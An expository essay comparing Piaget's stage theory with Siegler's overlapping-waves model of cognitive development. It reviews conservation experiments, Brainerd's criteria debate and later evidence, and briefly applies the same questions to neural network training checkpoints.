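# Stages or Overlapping Waves: How Cognitive Development Proceeds, in Children and in Neural Networks

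## Stages, strategies and what the dispute is about

Cognitive development is the growth of thinking from birth to adulthood, including how people come to reason, remember, classify, count and solve problems. Psychologists agree that children's thinking changes a great deal, but disagree about whether an eight-year-old thinks as a four-year-old does, only faster and with more knowledge, or thinks in a different way. Noba's *Cognitive Development in Childhood*, a teaching module for psychology students, compares the first kind of change to the growth of a pine tree, which gets a little wider every year and remains a pine tree, and the second to that of a ladybird, which passes through forms that look like different animals.

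The Swiss psychologist Jean Piaget (1896–1980) held that thinking develops through discrete stages, each different in kind from the one before. The American psychologist Robert Siegler proposed instead that a child of any age has several ways of solving the same problem, and that development changes how often the child uses each one. He called this the overlapping-waves model.

### Piaget's four stages

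The ages for Piaget's stages are approximate, and accounts of the theory differ by a year or so on when each stage ends.

In the sensorimotor stage, from birth to about 2, infants know the world through what they perceive and do. New Learning Online's *Piaget’s Stages of Child Development* reprints Piaget's description of an infant of four or five months reaching for a dangling watch. When Piaget covers the watch with a napkin, the infant pulls back the hand as though the watch no longer existed, although the same infant can easily remove a napkin from its face. Infants begin to search for hidden objects only towards the end of the first year.

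The preoperational stage lasts from about age 2 to 7. Children now use symbols when they talk, draw, and let one thing stand for another in play. But they tend to judge by one dimension at a time. If someone pours water from a wide glass into a tall thin one, most children under 7 say there is now more water.

From about 7 to about 12, children are in the concrete operational stage. Piaget used "operation" to mean an action that a person can carry out and reverse in the mind, as subtraction reverses addition. Children at this stage reason logically about objects and events in front of them, but not yet about hypotheses. A ten-year-old asked to find out what determines how long a pendulum takes to swing is likely to run a poor experiment. Noba gives the example of a boy who believes that weight determines the swing time, hangs the heaviest weight on the shortest string, pushes it hardest,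 and concludes that he was right.

The formal operational stage begins at about 12 and lasts for life. Adolescents can work out what would follow from an assumption they do not believe, and can test one factor while keeping the others constant. But this kind of reasoning tends not to appear without schooling in science, and some societies seem to lack it largely or completely.

### One trial of number conservation

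The evidence that children move from the second stage to the third comes largely from conservation tasks, which test whether a child knows that a quantity stays the same when its appearance changes. Gelman (1978), in *Cognitive Development*, describes the standard version for number. The experimenter sets out a row of ten red checkers, places a blue checker directly under each one so that the two rows are the same length, and asks whether both rows have the same number. Five-year-olds and eight-year-olds usually say yes. The experimenter then spreads out the red checkers while the child watches, so that the red row is longer, and asks again.

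A typical five-year-old now says there are more red checkers, because the red row is longer. A typical eight-year-old says the rows still have the same number, and can explain why. Piaget reported that children who answer correctly give three kinds of reason. Some point out that nobody has added or removed anything. Others say you could put the checkers back as they were. And some notice that one change makes up for another, which for the checkers would mean that the row is longer but the gaps in it are wider.

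Children can hold firmly to the wrong answer. Macmillan's *The Origins of Intellect* includes an exchange with Gui, a child of four years and four months, who had just traded six pennies for six flowers, one at a time. With the pennies in a row and the flowers in a bunch, Gui thought there were more pennies than flowers. In a related task with beads, some children thought the number had grown. Piaget asked them where the extra beads had come from, and the question surprised them. They had compared how the beads looked before and after, and had no interest in what had happened in between.

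Gelman and Baillargeon (1983), in *A Review of Some Piagetian Concepts*, note that many researchers have replicated these results and that the dispute is over what the failures mean.

### What Piaget meant by a stage

Piaget saw the failure with the checkers as a symptom of how the child's thinking as a whole was organised. Preschoolers who are shown a bouquet of six roses and four tulips and asked whether there are more roses or more flowers usually say more roses. Piaget explained these seemingly unrelated mistakes in the same way: the child cannot yet reverse an action in thought. To see that the row still has the same number of checkers, the child has to mentally undo the spreading. To compare the roses with the flowers, the child has to mentally split the bouquet into roses and tulips and put it back together, keeping the parts and the whole in mind at once.

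Piaget called such an organisation a "structured whole", and he and his colleagues wrote out logical and mathematical models of what these wholes contained. He was claiming much more than that children get better at things. A stage in this sense is a single organisation of thought behind many abilities, so a child's answers on one task should help predict the child's answers on tasks that look quite different.

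Piaget (1976), in *Piaget's Theory*, set two conditions for any set of stages. The stages must follow one another in a constant order, and the child must build each one rather than merely unfold it from a plan present at birth. Oklahoma State University's summary of the theory adds that children never skip a stage and that each later stage incorporates the earlier ones. Piaget also criticised Freud's practice of naming periods of childhood after one dominant trait (oral, anal and so on). He objected that the same trait also appears in the neighbouring periods, so calling it dominant in one may be arbitrary.

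That objection also matters for Piaget's own theory. If a five-year-old sometimes reasons about the checkers as an eight-year-old does, "preoperational" may also describe only what the child does most of the time.

### The staircase and the waves

In *Emerging Minds*, quoted in Time's *Learning Doesn't Work Like a Staircase* (2014), Siegler describes the traditional picture of development as a staircase. Children think in one way for a long while (the tread), then their thinking shifts suddenly upwards (the riser), and they settle on the next tread. Siegler's alternative is a "gradual ebbing and flowing of the frequencies of alternative ways of thinking". In this picture of overlapping waves, each wave stands for one strategy, meaning one identifiable way of solving a problem. Several waves are always in motion, and a new one can begin to rise long before an old one has gone.

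On this view, the younger child's mistake with the checkers comes from one strategy among several, and quite a sensible one, since a longer row usually does contain more objects. Houdé and Borst (2014), in *Measuring inhibitory control in children and adults*, point out that children's counting books often show one giraffe, then two hippopotamuses, then three crocodiles, in rows that lengthen as the numbers grow. An older child may still have the rule of thumb that longer means more, but have learned when not to trust it.

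On both accounts, most five-year-olds choose the longer row and most eight-year-olds do not. The accounts differ on what happens in between, and on what one child does from one trial to the next. The dispute is hard to settle partly because a common way of reporting results can make overlapping waves look like stages. Suppose that researchers give many conservation trials to children of four ages and record how the child reached each answer. The figures here are invented.

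| Age | Judges by length | Counts both rows | Reasons that nothing was added or removed | Commonest strategy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 70% | 20% | 10% | Length |
| 5 | 50% | 30% | 20% | Length |
| 6 | 25% | 40% | 35% | Counting |
| 7 | 10% | 30% | 60% | Reasoning |

All three strategies are in use at every age, and no strategy's share moves by more than 25 points from one age to the next. In the last column alone, the same children seem to climb a staircase, judging by length at 4 and 5, counting at 6 and reasoning at 7. Between 5 and 6 the label switches from length to counting, although counting has gained only ten points, and the six-year-old "counters" do something other than count on 60% of their trials. Siegler has a similar complaint about much of the earlier research. According to Bower, in *Learning in Waves*, researchers looking for the typical strategy of each age filtered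 out the variation around it, and Siegler thinks the staircase disappears once they put the variation back.

The table's numbers are made up, but even real percentages like these would not show that Siegler is right, because they pool many children. Half of the five-year-olds' answers might rest on length because every child sometimes judges by length and sometimes doesn't, or because half of the children always judge by length and the other half never do. If each child switched strategies abruptly, but at a different age, the pooled percentages would still change gradually with age.

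To tell these possibilities apart, researchers have to give the same child the same kind of problem many times. A Macmillan textbook reports that Siegler did this for number conservation and found that most five-year-olds used at least three strategies. The same child would choose the longer row on one trial, say on another that spreading a row changes nothing, and count on a third. A defender of stages can reply that this mixing occurs during the transition between two stages and reveals little about the long periods before and after it.

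Fischer and Bullock (1984), in *Cognitive Development In School-Age Children*, took a middle position. They rejected stages as Piaget described them but thought a weaker kind probably exists, in which children's behaviour reorganises fairly quickly across many domains, though not all.

### The same question about neural networks

A neural network is a computer program that turns one set of numbers into another. In a language model, the kind of network behind chatbots, the input represents text, and the output gives a probability for each token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. The network calculates the output through long chains of additions, multiplications and other simple steps. The adjustable numbers in these calculations are called weights, and large models have many billions of them. The weights start as random values, so a new network's predictions are useless.

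Training improves the predictions by changing the weights. The network predicts the next token in a piece of real text, and a formula compares the prediction with the token that actually followed. The result is a single number, the loss, which is higher the worse the prediction was. Language models generally use the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the correct token: a probability of 0.25 gives a loss of about 1.39, and a probability of 0.5 gives about 0.69. Calculus then tells the training program which way to nudge each weight so that the loss falls. In its simplest form the change is

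new weight = old weight − η × (∂L/∂w)

where L is the loss, w is the weight, and η is a small number that sets the size of the step. The program repeats this on fresh text, often hundreds of thousands of times. Along the way researchers save copies of all the weights. Each copy is a checkpoint, and they can load it later to test what the network could do at that moment.

Researchers now divide the training of neural networks into stages too, and the doubts about children's stages also apply there. Each training step changes the weights only slightly, yet an ability can seem to appear all at once, sometimes because of how it is scored. Suppose a network has to choose between two answers, and over four checkpoints the probability it gives to the correct one rises from 0.3 to 0.45, 0.55 and 0.7. A researcher who records only the more probable answer will write down wrong, wrong, right, right.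 The last column of the table loses information in the same way. With networks, researchers can save as many checkpoints as they have room for and go back to any of them, which they can't do with children.

### What has to be settled

Much of the disagreement is about what counts as a stage. Fischer and Bullock complained that fuzzy criteria had obscured the whole controversy. They observed that learning to add changes a child's behaviour in kind, but hardly anyone would call it a new stage of development. A useful definition has to exclude cases like that and be strict enough that some proposed stage, in a child or in a network, could fail to meet it.

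Studies that test each child only once cannot observe a change as it happens. In *The microgenetic method*, Siegler and Crowley (1991) recommended following individual children throughout a change, observing them frequently relative to the speed of the change, and analysing every trial. Closer observation can change the picture considerably. On Piaget's original hidden-toy task, infants go fairly quickly from not reaching to reaching near the end of their first year. But Noba describes a study by Adele Diamond that varied how long infants had to wait before reaching. At six months they retrieved the toy after waits of up to two seconds, and at seven months after waits of up to four. Van Dijk, Burman and Cox have planned a three-year study that will follow children from the age of 5, with measurements every six months and periods of daily testing in between. It covers the years in which Piaget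 placed the move to concrete operations.

The hardest question is whether researchers find stages or impose them. Fischer and Bullock imagine a boy who, in pretend play, first masters the role of father, and a girl who first masters the role of mother. Later each can manage both roles, and later still each can make the two interact, though the boy puts the father in charge and the girl puts the mother in charge. The two children follow different sequences in detail, but the sequences are identical if we describe the steps more abstractly, as one role, then two roles, then a relation between roles. Both descriptions are true, so even when stages fit the data on a child's development or a network's training run, we would still want to know whether other researchers, using other tasks and looking more or less often, would put the boundaries in the same places.

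## What makes a developmental change a stage

Psychologists have proposed several lists of criteria that a change must meet to count as a stage, and the lists overlap but are not identical. Piaget's own list grew over the years. *The stage question in cognitive-developmental theory* (Brainerd, 1978) gathered five criteria from papers that Piaget and his collaborator Bärbel Inhelder published between 1956 and 1960.

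Piaget's minimum requirement for stages was an invariant sequence, meaning that abilities from different stages must appear in the same order everywhere, although the ages may vary. In his example from geometry, children in New Guinea might grasp Euclidean ideas such as distance much earlier or later than children in Geneva, but both groups should first grasp topological ideas, such as whether a figure is open or closed. The cognitive structure criterion requires each stage to have its own "structured whole", an organisation of mental operations that underlies the main abilities of that stage.

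Integration means that each later stage incorporates the earlier one. A child who understands conservation, such as knowing that pouring water doesn't change its amount, must already know that it is still the same water and that things continue to exist when out of sight. Consolidation means that each stage completes one ability and prepares for another. In the preoperational stage, children finish learning that poured water is still the same water and prepare for conservation. Equilibration, a late addition, treats development as a series of balances, each more stable than the last. Piaget did not say what observers should expect to see. Brainerd took equilibration to mean that new abilities arrive in spurts separated by quieter periods.

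In *Stage-Related Properties of Cognitive Development* (1971), the American psychologist John Flavell asked what people usually imply when they call something a stage, and he identified four properties. The first is that thinking changes in quality, as when a child stops comparing the lengths of the two rows of checkers and starts asking whether anyone has added one. (A child who merely compares lengths more accurately has improved in quantity.) The second is that the change is abrupt, so that a child who failed the checkers task in March passes it reliably in April, instead of taking two years over it. The third is concurrence, meaning that the abilities assigned to a stage appear at about the same time. For example, a child who masters the checkers task soon also sees that a bouquet holds more flowers than roses. The fourth is that these abilities form structures, working together as addition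 and subtraction do for a child who uses one to check the other.

Structure is on both lists. Abruptness and concurrence are explicit only on Flavell's, and he doubted that development normally shows either.

### When a stage explains anything

Brainerd asked what we could conclude if children did meet Piaget's criteria. He began by distinguishing three uses of the word "stage". The first is as a metaphor, which evokes a picture of development without committing the writer to any measurement. Brainerd thought Lawrence Kohlberg's stages of moral reasoning could be seen this way, because placing a child in one does not imply that the child will behave in any particular way.

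Most writers use "stage" descriptively. They divide the way a behaviour changes with age into a few segments. Piaget's account of number has three. At first children cannot match the items in two rows one to one. Then they can, but they think the numbers differ once someone rearranges the rows. Finally they also conserve number, recognising that rearrangement does not change it. These descriptions are clear and useful, but another psychologist could divide the same change into two segments or five, and nothing about the children would make one division more correct than another.

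Brainerd required more of an explanatory stage. The theorist must describe behaviours that change with age, propose causes that link them, and say how to measure those causes independently of the behaviours. To show why measurement matters, he imagined a mother who asks why her one-year-old sucks his thumb and is told that he is in Freud's oral stage. Freud's theory does propose a cause, psychological forces centred on the mouth. But if the only evidence for those forces is that babies suck things, the answer merely restates the behaviour she asked about.

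Brainerd's example of stages that pass his test comes from salamander embryos. George Coghill (1929) divided the development of their movement into five stages: muscular contraction, flexure, coiling, reversal of flexure, and swimming. He also described the neurological events that accompany each stage, which an anatomist can look for without observing how the embryo moves. So "because it is in the flexure stage" is a real explanation of why an embryo contracts when someone strokes its skin. It refers to the condition of the nervous system, and it could turn out to be false.

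Piaget and his colleagues often used stages to explain how children performed. They found that children tended to remember a picture of sticks arranged by length better six months after seeing it than one week after, and they attributed this to more of the children having reached the concrete operational stage by then. That explanation is empty if "concrete operational" is only a name for how children of that age perform. Whether stages explain performance also mattered in practice, because some preschool programmes told teachers never to teach anything beyond a child's current stage.

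The journal printed 27 commentaries with the article, and many attacked this demand for a separately measured cause. Robert Ennis replied to Brainerd that chemists explained things by atoms, and biologists by genes, before anyone could independently identify or measure either. Ennis thought even everyday explanations could be informative. Suppose a colleague asks why the boss snapped at her and hears that the boss is in a grumpy mood. She learns that she probably did nothing wrong, even if the only evidence for the mood is that the boss has snapped at other people too.

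Brainerd answered that scientists had always meant genes and electrons to be measurable, and lacked only the technology. An electron had a mass and a charge, so physicists knew what to look for. With Piaget's stages, he saw nothing to look for except the behaviour they were supposed to explain. His answer oversimplifies early genetics. Biologists worked out rules of inheritance long before they knew what genes consisted of, and those rules were useful because they predicted the results of new crosses.

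Prediction is also a better way to avoid the circularity. Ina Uzgiris pointed out that a researcher can determine a child's stage from one set of tasks and use it to predict how the child will do on another. "She fails the checkers task because she is preoperational" is then informative, provided that the evidence for "preoperational" came from tasks with roses, beads and water. Flavell, in his own commentary, distinguished two kinds of explanation that Brainerd had conflated. A researcher can explain a child's answer by the child's stage without being able to explain how the child reached that stage, just as a researcher can explain an adult's mistake by the limits of memory without knowing how memory develops.

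The circularity objection still applies to anyone who infers a stage from one behaviour and then explains that behaviour by the stage, but it does not rule out stages that predict performance across tasks. Toomela (2000) makes a similar, later defence of stages in *Stages of Mental Development*. He argues that every component of a developing mind is both a cause and a product, so searching for independent causes is misguided. He would instead define a stage by a constraint common to many different behaviours. This definition is workable but does not explain why the constraint lifts when it does, whereas Coghill could at least point to something in the embryo.

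### Orders that could not have been otherwise

Piaget's criteria were meant to identify stages even though their causes were unknown. If children everywhere acquire certain abilities in the same order, that suggests something in their biology sets the order, even if nobody has found it yet. Brainerd's best-known objection is that the tests themselves guarantee some of these orders, so no biological cause is needed to explain them.

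Brainerd used the term "measurement sequence" for an order in which the later test contains everything in the earlier one and more. His example was addition and multiplication. Multiplying is adding the same number repeatedly, so a child who can multiply must be able to add. We expect to find children who can do neither, children who can only add, and children who can do both. If a child passed a multiplication test and failed an addition test, we would suspect the tests. We still have to explain how children learn to add and multiply, but not why they learn to add first.

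He also gave the example of calculus. Nobody learns to differentiate polynomials before learning to multiply, yet no one thinks the brain has a multiplication stage followed by a calculus stage. Many of Piaget's sequences look similar, in that the later ability depends on the earlier one. A child cannot conserve the match between two rows without first being able to make the match, and formal operations, by Piaget's definition, work on the products of concrete operations. Integration and consolidation have the same problem, because in practice both amount to predicting that one ability will appear before another.

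Several commentators replied that people can solve one task in many ways, so the contents of a test do not show what a child needs to pass it. Joseph Scandura noted that a child can find 3 × 2 without adding, by drawing a grid of three columns and two rows and counting the cells. Thomas Berndt made the same point about children who memorise their multiplication tables. Children usually learn addition first, but perhaps only because schools teach it first.

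Ellen Markman showed how easily a familiar fact can be mistaken for a logical necessity. Children usually realise that a ball of clay keeps its amount when rolled out before they realise that it keeps its weight. Brainerd called this a measurement sequence because the weight test also requires a child to understand a pan balance. Markman imagined the reverse order, in which children could check their beliefs about weight on the balance and only later infer that the amount of clay stays the same too. Children do not develop this way, but it took observation to find that out. Flavell suspected that if weight had come first, someone would have found a way to prove that it had to.

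The strongest counterexamples to Brainerd's argument came from Kurt Fischer's laboratory. In one study of pretend play, preschoolers managed a story with three dolls acting independently before they managed one with two. In another study, on sorting objects, children mastered a simple task and a larger task that included it at almost the same time. A psychologist who predicted the order of mastery from which task seemed to include the other would have been wrong in both studies.

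In his reply, Brainerd moved to much more radical ground. He argued that even after setting measurement sequences aside, no data could show whether an invariant sequence exists, because tests make two kinds of mistake. Some children pass by luck or by an irrelevant method, and some who understand the concept fail anyway, perhaps because the wording confuses them. In simplified notation, the expected share of children who pass a test item is

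share passing = P + (1 − P) × f − P × m

where P is the share who really have the concept, f is the chance that a child without it passes, and m is the chance that a child with it fails. Suppose that half of a group have concept A and half have concept B. If the test for A has f = 0.3 and m = 0.1, then 60% of the children pass it. If the test for B has f = 0.05 and m = 0.3, only 37.5% pass. (These figures are invented.) Concept A seems to come well before B, although equal numbers of children have each. Brainerd saw no way of correcting for this, because the two kinds of error push in opposite directions and researchers do not know the size of either.

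The equation is right, and it is a good reason to distrust any claim about order that rests on a single pair of pass rates. But it does not follow that no evidence could help. If A comes before B on a dozen pairs of tests that differ in wording, materials and scoring, it is unlikely that the errors favoured A every time. The argument would also invalidate much of Brainerd's case against Piaget in the original article, where he used the ages at which children pass various tests to show that concrete operational abilities arrive over many years.

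Brainerd went too far in suggesting that fixed order fails as a criterion if any measurement sequences exist. As Berndt observed, that would follow only if all the sequences were measurement sequences. But the objection still means that someone who offers a fixed order as evidence for stages has to show that children could have acquired that particular pair of abilities in the reverse order.

### The snail on the board

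Piaget took the structures in his theory from mathematics, and Brainerd chose one of the simplest to examine. The task uses a snail shell on a narrow strip of cardboard, which lies on a table marked with a reference line. Both the snail and the cardboard can move towards the line or away from it. If the snail moves five centimetres towards the line while the cardboard slides three centimetres away from it, the child has to work out that the snail is only two centimetres closer. Piaget reported that children do not solve such problems until adolescence.

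Brainerd described the structure of the problem with four operations. I leaves everything as it is, N reverses the direction of the snail, R reverses the direction of the cardboard, and C reverses both. Doing any two of them in succession always has the same effect as doing one of the four. Adding I before or after another operation makes no difference, so the table shows only the other three:

| First operation | then N | then R | then C |
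|---|---|---|---|
| N | I | C | R |
| R | C | I | N |
| C | R | N | I |

Mathematicians call this pattern the Klein four-group, and Piaget called it the INRC group. He found the same pattern in other problems that children first solve in adolescence, and concluded that it is one of the mental structures of the formal operational stage. He then explained adolescents' success on the snail problem by saying that they have acquired this structure.

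Brainerd objected that the table describes the problem, and not necessarily the thinking of a person who solves it. It holds for snails and cardboard whether or not anybody is thinking about them. Some children show that they understand how the movements combine. Piaget quoted a boy, Do, aged nine years and eleven months, who laid one measuring strip on another and explained that the difference was how much farther the snail had gone than the plank. The table may also describe Do's reasoning, but it doesn't show where that reasoning came from.

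Brainerd also argued that the structure is not special to adolescence. In the checkers task, the experimenter can lengthen or shorten each of two rows. Reversing the change to one row, the other, both or neither gives the same table, and eight-year-olds pass the task. Berndt had a good answer, which was that Piaget distinguished formal operations by the use of two kinds of reversal at once, undoing a movement and offsetting it with another. The snail problem requires both, but a child can pass the checkers task with one, by noticing that the experimenter could push the long row back together.

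Annette Karmiloff-Smith gave an example of children reaching the same right answer with different ideas. Seven-year-olds can learn to balance a beam by multiplying each weight by its distance from the pivot, as twelve-year-olds do. The experimenter then moves the pivot off centre and lets the children hang weights only at the two ends. Both age groups still balance the beam. The experimenter then asks them to add two more weights. The seven-year-olds, who have learned the procedure without understanding why it works, hang an identical weight at each end, which tips the beam towards its longer arm.

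These replies weaken the claim that children have Piaget's adolescent structures at eight. But they rely on one task having several solutions, which also makes it harder to defend Piaget's method of finding structures. If a child can pass the checkers task without using the whole INRC pattern, then the pattern in a task is a poor guide to the pattern in the child's thinking. Toomela replies that a person's mental representation must match the task in some respect, or the person could not solve it. That is surely true, but the match could be very partial. To show that a structure exists in the mind, a researcher has to use it to predict something that a correct answer alone does not reveal, such as where the next two weights will go.

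The balance beam also helps with an objection in Brainerd's reply, which he called the "how much more is different" dilemma. He saw no rule for deciding when a difference in amount becomes a difference in kind. There may be no general rule, but if two groups of children get the same score on a problem and then make different kinds of errors on an extension of it, they differ in more than amount.

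### Sudden changes and simultaneous ones

Brainerd thought equilibration was the only one of Piaget's five criteria that could give good grounds for believing in stages. If abilities arrived in spurts with lulls between them, they would probably share a cause. For example, bodies grow in a spurt at puberty because hormones change, and children's reading and arithmetic improve in a spurt when they start school.

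The school example also shows the limits of this evidence, since a new timetable can cause a spurt as easily as a new organisation of thought can. Development without spurts can still have a biological cause. The anatomist Kathleen Gibson pointed out that the human cortex matures gradually from infancy until puberty or later, with no sudden change in its tissue after infancy. Thinking that depends on the cortex could mature just as gradually.

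David Klahr noted that whether a change looks sudden also depends on how often one observes behaviour and how much of it one observes. In his article, Brainerd treated gradual change as an established finding, but in his reply he said that nobody had properly tested it, because slow progress across a whole stage could consist of many small jumps in single concepts. He proposed a test borrowed from research on how students memorise pairs of words. In the model to be tested, a child learning to conserve is always in one of three states, in which the probability of a right answer is 0, some fixed value p, or 1, and moves between them in a single step. If the model is right, the child's success rate in the middle state should stay at p from trial to trial until it jumps to 1. If it rises gradually instead, the model is wrong. Brainerd's first results, from teaching children conservation, favoured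 the three-state model.

A Piagetian stage requires many concepts to change abruptly together, so an abrupt change in one concept is not enough. Fischer and Bullock suggested two signs of such a reorganisation, both from research on infants: a spurt on a continuous scale of development, and a temporary drop in how stable a child's behaviour is across a set of tasks.

Concurrence, or progress on different tasks at the same age, matters more than Brainerd's article allowed. Albert Yonas and Lawrence Carleton imagined that logic determines the order in which children acquire skills on every task. Even then, they argued, a child who moved up on a wide variety of tasks at the same age would be convincing evidence of a common underlying process, because the logic of one task doesn't determine when a child progresses on another. Siegler agreed with much of the article but was struck by how often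 children seemed to adopt similar approaches to different tasks at similar ages. He thought this needed explaining whether or not it was called a stage.

Showing concurrence requires finding out whether individual children acquire two abilities at about the same time. Researchers commonly gave two tests to children of various ages instead and reported that the scores were correlated, but any two things that grow with age will correlate in such a group. Fischer and two colleagues, for example, found a correlation of 0.88 between classification skill and shoe size in children aged two to seven.

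Piaget knew that children conserve amount, weight and volume at different ages, although all three seem to need the same operations. He called such gaps horizontal décalage and treated them as a feature of the stage. Markman found no clear rule for telling a décalage from evidence against the theory. Concurrence can therefore count as a test only if the theorist says beforehand how large a gap would count against the theory.

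### Six criteria

This dispute yields six criteria for a stage. Fixed order comes from Piaget, and Brainerd adds the condition that the tests must not guarantee it. Qualitative difference, abruptness and concurrence come from Flavell, though abruptness also captures Brainerd's reading of equilibration. Organising structure comes from both Piaget and Flavell, and the independently measured cause comes from Brainerd. Integration and consolidation are not listed separately because they add no predictions beyond those of fixed order.

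| Criterion | What would fail it | For a descriptive stage | For an explanatory stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed order | Some individuals acquire the later ability first, and this holds up on different tests | Needed | Needed |
| Qualitative difference | Older children use the same method as younger ones, only faster or on larger problems | Needed | Needed |
| Abruptness | An individual's success rises steadily, with no faster period between slower ones | Not needed | Useful evidence |
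| Concurrence | The same individual acquires the stage's abilities further apart than the theorist allowed in advance | Needed if the stage covers several abilities | Needed |
| Organising structure | Knowing how a child solves some of the tasks does not help to predict how the child solves the others | Not needed | Needed |
| Independently measured cause | Nobody can measure the cause apart from the behaviour, or the behaviour changes when the cause has not | Not needed | Needed |

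Here, a descriptive stage must differ in kind from other stages, because otherwise "stage" would mean no more than "age group". This standard is stricter than that of Brainerd, who would have accepted any clear division of a changing behaviour into segments. The change need not be abrupt, since a gradual change can still end somewhere quite different from where it began, but the more gradual it is, the more the exact boundary is the researcher's choice.

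Two abilities can appear at the same time without sharing an organising structure in the child's mind. They may arrive in the same month, for example, because a teacher introduced both. If they do share a structure, the kind of errors a child makes on one task should predict the kind the same child makes on the other.

A theory that meets every criterion except the measured cause does more than describe development but does not fully explain it. It can explain why a child who fails with the checkers also fails with the roses, but not why the child stops failing at seven rather than five. Coghill's stages do explain that sort of timing. The criteria apply to anything that changes over time and that researchers can test repeatedly, including a neural network in training, where they can at least look for the cause directly in the weights.

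## How Piaget's stages fared against the evidence

If Piaget was right that conservation, classification and ordering all depend on reversible operations, a child who gains one of these abilities should gain the others at about the same age, or at least in an order the theory can explain. Psychologists ran hundreds of studies on his tasks in the 1960s and 1970s, and the results gave little support to broad stages but more to some narrower claims.

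### Abilities that arrive years apart

Piaget himself reported that children do not conserve number until about 6 or 7, the amount of clay until about 8, or its weight until about 10, although the same reasoning solves all three problems. He called these gaps horizontal décalage. They mean that a child can be concrete operational about number but preoperational about the weight of clay for three years or more.

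Gelman and Baillargeon reviewed studies that gave several of Piaget's tasks to the same children, and most found only weak correlations between the tasks. Tuddenham, for example, compared arranging objects in order with transitive inference (working out that A is longer than C after learning that A is longer than B and B is longer than C). The correlation was 0.28 and not statistically significant.

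Weak correlations do not refute Piaget's theory, because he never said that all the abilities of a stage appear together. He thought some were prerequisites for others. But abilities often did not appear in the order he predicted, either. He held that children build the concept of number out of classifying and ordering, so they should not conserve number long before they can say whether a bouquet has more roses or more flowers. But most children conserve number by 6 or 7 and do not fully grasp the question about the flowers until 9 or 10. When Tomlinson-Keasey and colleagues followed children over time, 13 of them passed tasks like the flowers question before they conserved amount, 12 passed them afterwards, and 13 achieved both at the same time, so it is hard to see either ability as a prerequisite for the other.

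Osherson tested the organising structure more directly. He derived theorems from the axioms of a formal version of Piaget's model of concrete operations, and turned some of the theorems into problems about lengths and classes. Because each theorem depended on particular axioms, he could use the problems a child had already failed to predict which others the child would fail. Children did about equally well on lengths and classes overall, but made different patterns of errors on the two. Piaget's supporters could answer that the axioms were wrong and that some other structure underlies both kinds of problem. Gelman and Baillargeon accept that nobody can rule this out, but nobody can derive predictions from the other structure until someone describes it.

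The results are more favourable to Piaget when the tasks are closely related. Schonfeld (1990), in *The Child's Understanding of Correspondence Relations*, asked 64 children aged 4 to 7 which of two puppets had more sweets. Rows of coloured dots represented the sweets, in eight kinds of arrangement. In some, the longer row had more dots; in others, the rows were equally long but one was denser. In the hardest, one puppet got more in the morning and the other got more in the afternoon. Children who did well on one kind of arrangement tended to do well on the others, and a single statistical factor summarised the results. Age explains some of this consistency, but the results suggest that knowledge of quantity may have its own organisation, even if it does not share one with knowledge of classes.

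### What younger children can do

Other researchers changed Piaget's tasks to find out what made them hard. In his three-mountains task, a child looks at a model landscape and has to show what a doll on another side would see. Children under 6 tend to choose their own view. Borke added scenes with familiar toys, such as a lake with a sailboat, a horse and a cow, and let children answer by turning a copy of the scene. Three- and four-year-olds were right between 79% and 93% of the time on the toy scenes. When they answered the same way on the mountains task, three-year-olds were right 42% of the time and four-year-olds 67%.

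Koslowski gave preschoolers ten sticks to arrange by length, and by Piaget's standards many of them had no ability to do it. When she gave those children four sticks instead, 75% ordered them correctly. Markman changed only the words in the number conservation task. She asked some four- and five-year-olds about individual things, such as soldiers or trees, and others about the same things as a group, such as an army or a forest. Children asked about individual things did poorly, while those asked about a group averaged 3.2 correct judgments out of 4 and could explain them. If children failed the task because they were unable to look past the length of a row, the change in wording should not have helped.

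Rochel Gelman's "magic" studies avoided the conservation question. Children aged 2½ to 5 learned that one of two small groups of objects was the winner, and then the experimenter secretly changed one of the groups. If an object had disappeared, the children noticed that the number was wrong and said something must have been taken. If the objects were only closer together or a different colour, the children noticed but said the number was unaffected. Cognitive psychologists have often cited this result to reject Piaget's stages, as Kusaka (1993) notes in *R. Gelman's Experiment (1972) in the Developmental Ideas of Cognitive Psychology*.

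Gelman's magic task requires a child to know which kinds of change affect number but not, as Piaget's conservation task does, to keep track of whether two equal rows still match. Gelman stressed that young children succeed mainly with two to five objects and seem reluctant to reason about numbers they cannot represent exactly. An older child will agree that two rows match without knowing how many objects are in either.

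Later studies did not support some claims of early competence. In *Cognitive Capacity of Very Young Children*, Mehler and Bever reported that children between 2 years 6 months and 3 years 2 months could tell which of two rows had more objects, but that performance then declined and did not recover until after 4 years 6 months. Beilin (1968) tried to replicate this in *Cognitive Capacities of Young Children* but did not find the decline and recovery. Hunt later showed that the result depended heavily on what experimenters expected. Those who believed that two-year-olds would do well came closest to reproducing it.

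Researchers also disagree about what young children know when they succeed. Gelman and Gallistel described a child of 2½ who counted three objects as "two, six, ten" and, when asked how many there were, said "ten". The words were wrong, but the child used one per object, kept them in the same order and took the last one as the total. Gelman and Gallistel concluded that principles of counting guide children from very early on. Le Corre and Carey (2008), in *Why the verbal counting principles are constructed out of representations of small sets*, credit this work with overturning Piaget's view that children have no concept of number until about 6. But they argue that children construct the counting principles from simpler representations of small sets. If so, children do have to build something new, as Piaget thought, but they do it at a younger age than he believed.

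Infants are harder still to test because they cannot answer questions. Researchers can measure how long a baby looks at an event and take a long look as a sign of surprise, but van der Maas and Molenaar (1995) warn in *Catastrophe analysis of discontinuous development* that such measures can credit children with an understanding they lack. Piaget insisted on a spoken justification, which instead fails some children who do understand. Reaching tests can also underestimate what infants understand. Infants in Diamond's study could find a hidden toy after a short wait but not after a longer one, so an infant who fails may have forgotten where the toy was.

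Older children turned out to know less than the theory implied. Markman found in another study that until about 11, most children who answer the question about flowers correctly treat the answer as a fact that has to be checked, and do not see that it must be true. Piaget and Bullinger showed children a zigzag row of seven discs, each 0.2 millimetres wider than the last. Neighbouring discs looked equal, but the last was visibly wider than the first. Only children of about 11 or older could resolve the contradiction by concluding that the discs must get wider all along the row. Children therefore have some ability to put things in order at 3, but still lack an important part of it at 10.

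### Teaching children to conserve

Piaget thought children could learn only what their existing structures allowed them to take in, so training should do little for a child who showed no sign of conserving. Early training studies seemed to support him. But in 1969, Gelman trained five-year-olds who had failed every conservation test, using 32 sets of six problems. On each problem, the child saw three rows of chips or three sticks. The child picked two with the same number or length, or two that differed, and was told whether the choice was right. Length and number pointed to the same answer on the first problem of a set and conflicted on the next four. After training, the children were nearly perfect on conservation of number and length. They also gave mostly correct answers about liquid and clay, which the training had not covered, and the gains lasted for the two to three weeks of the study.

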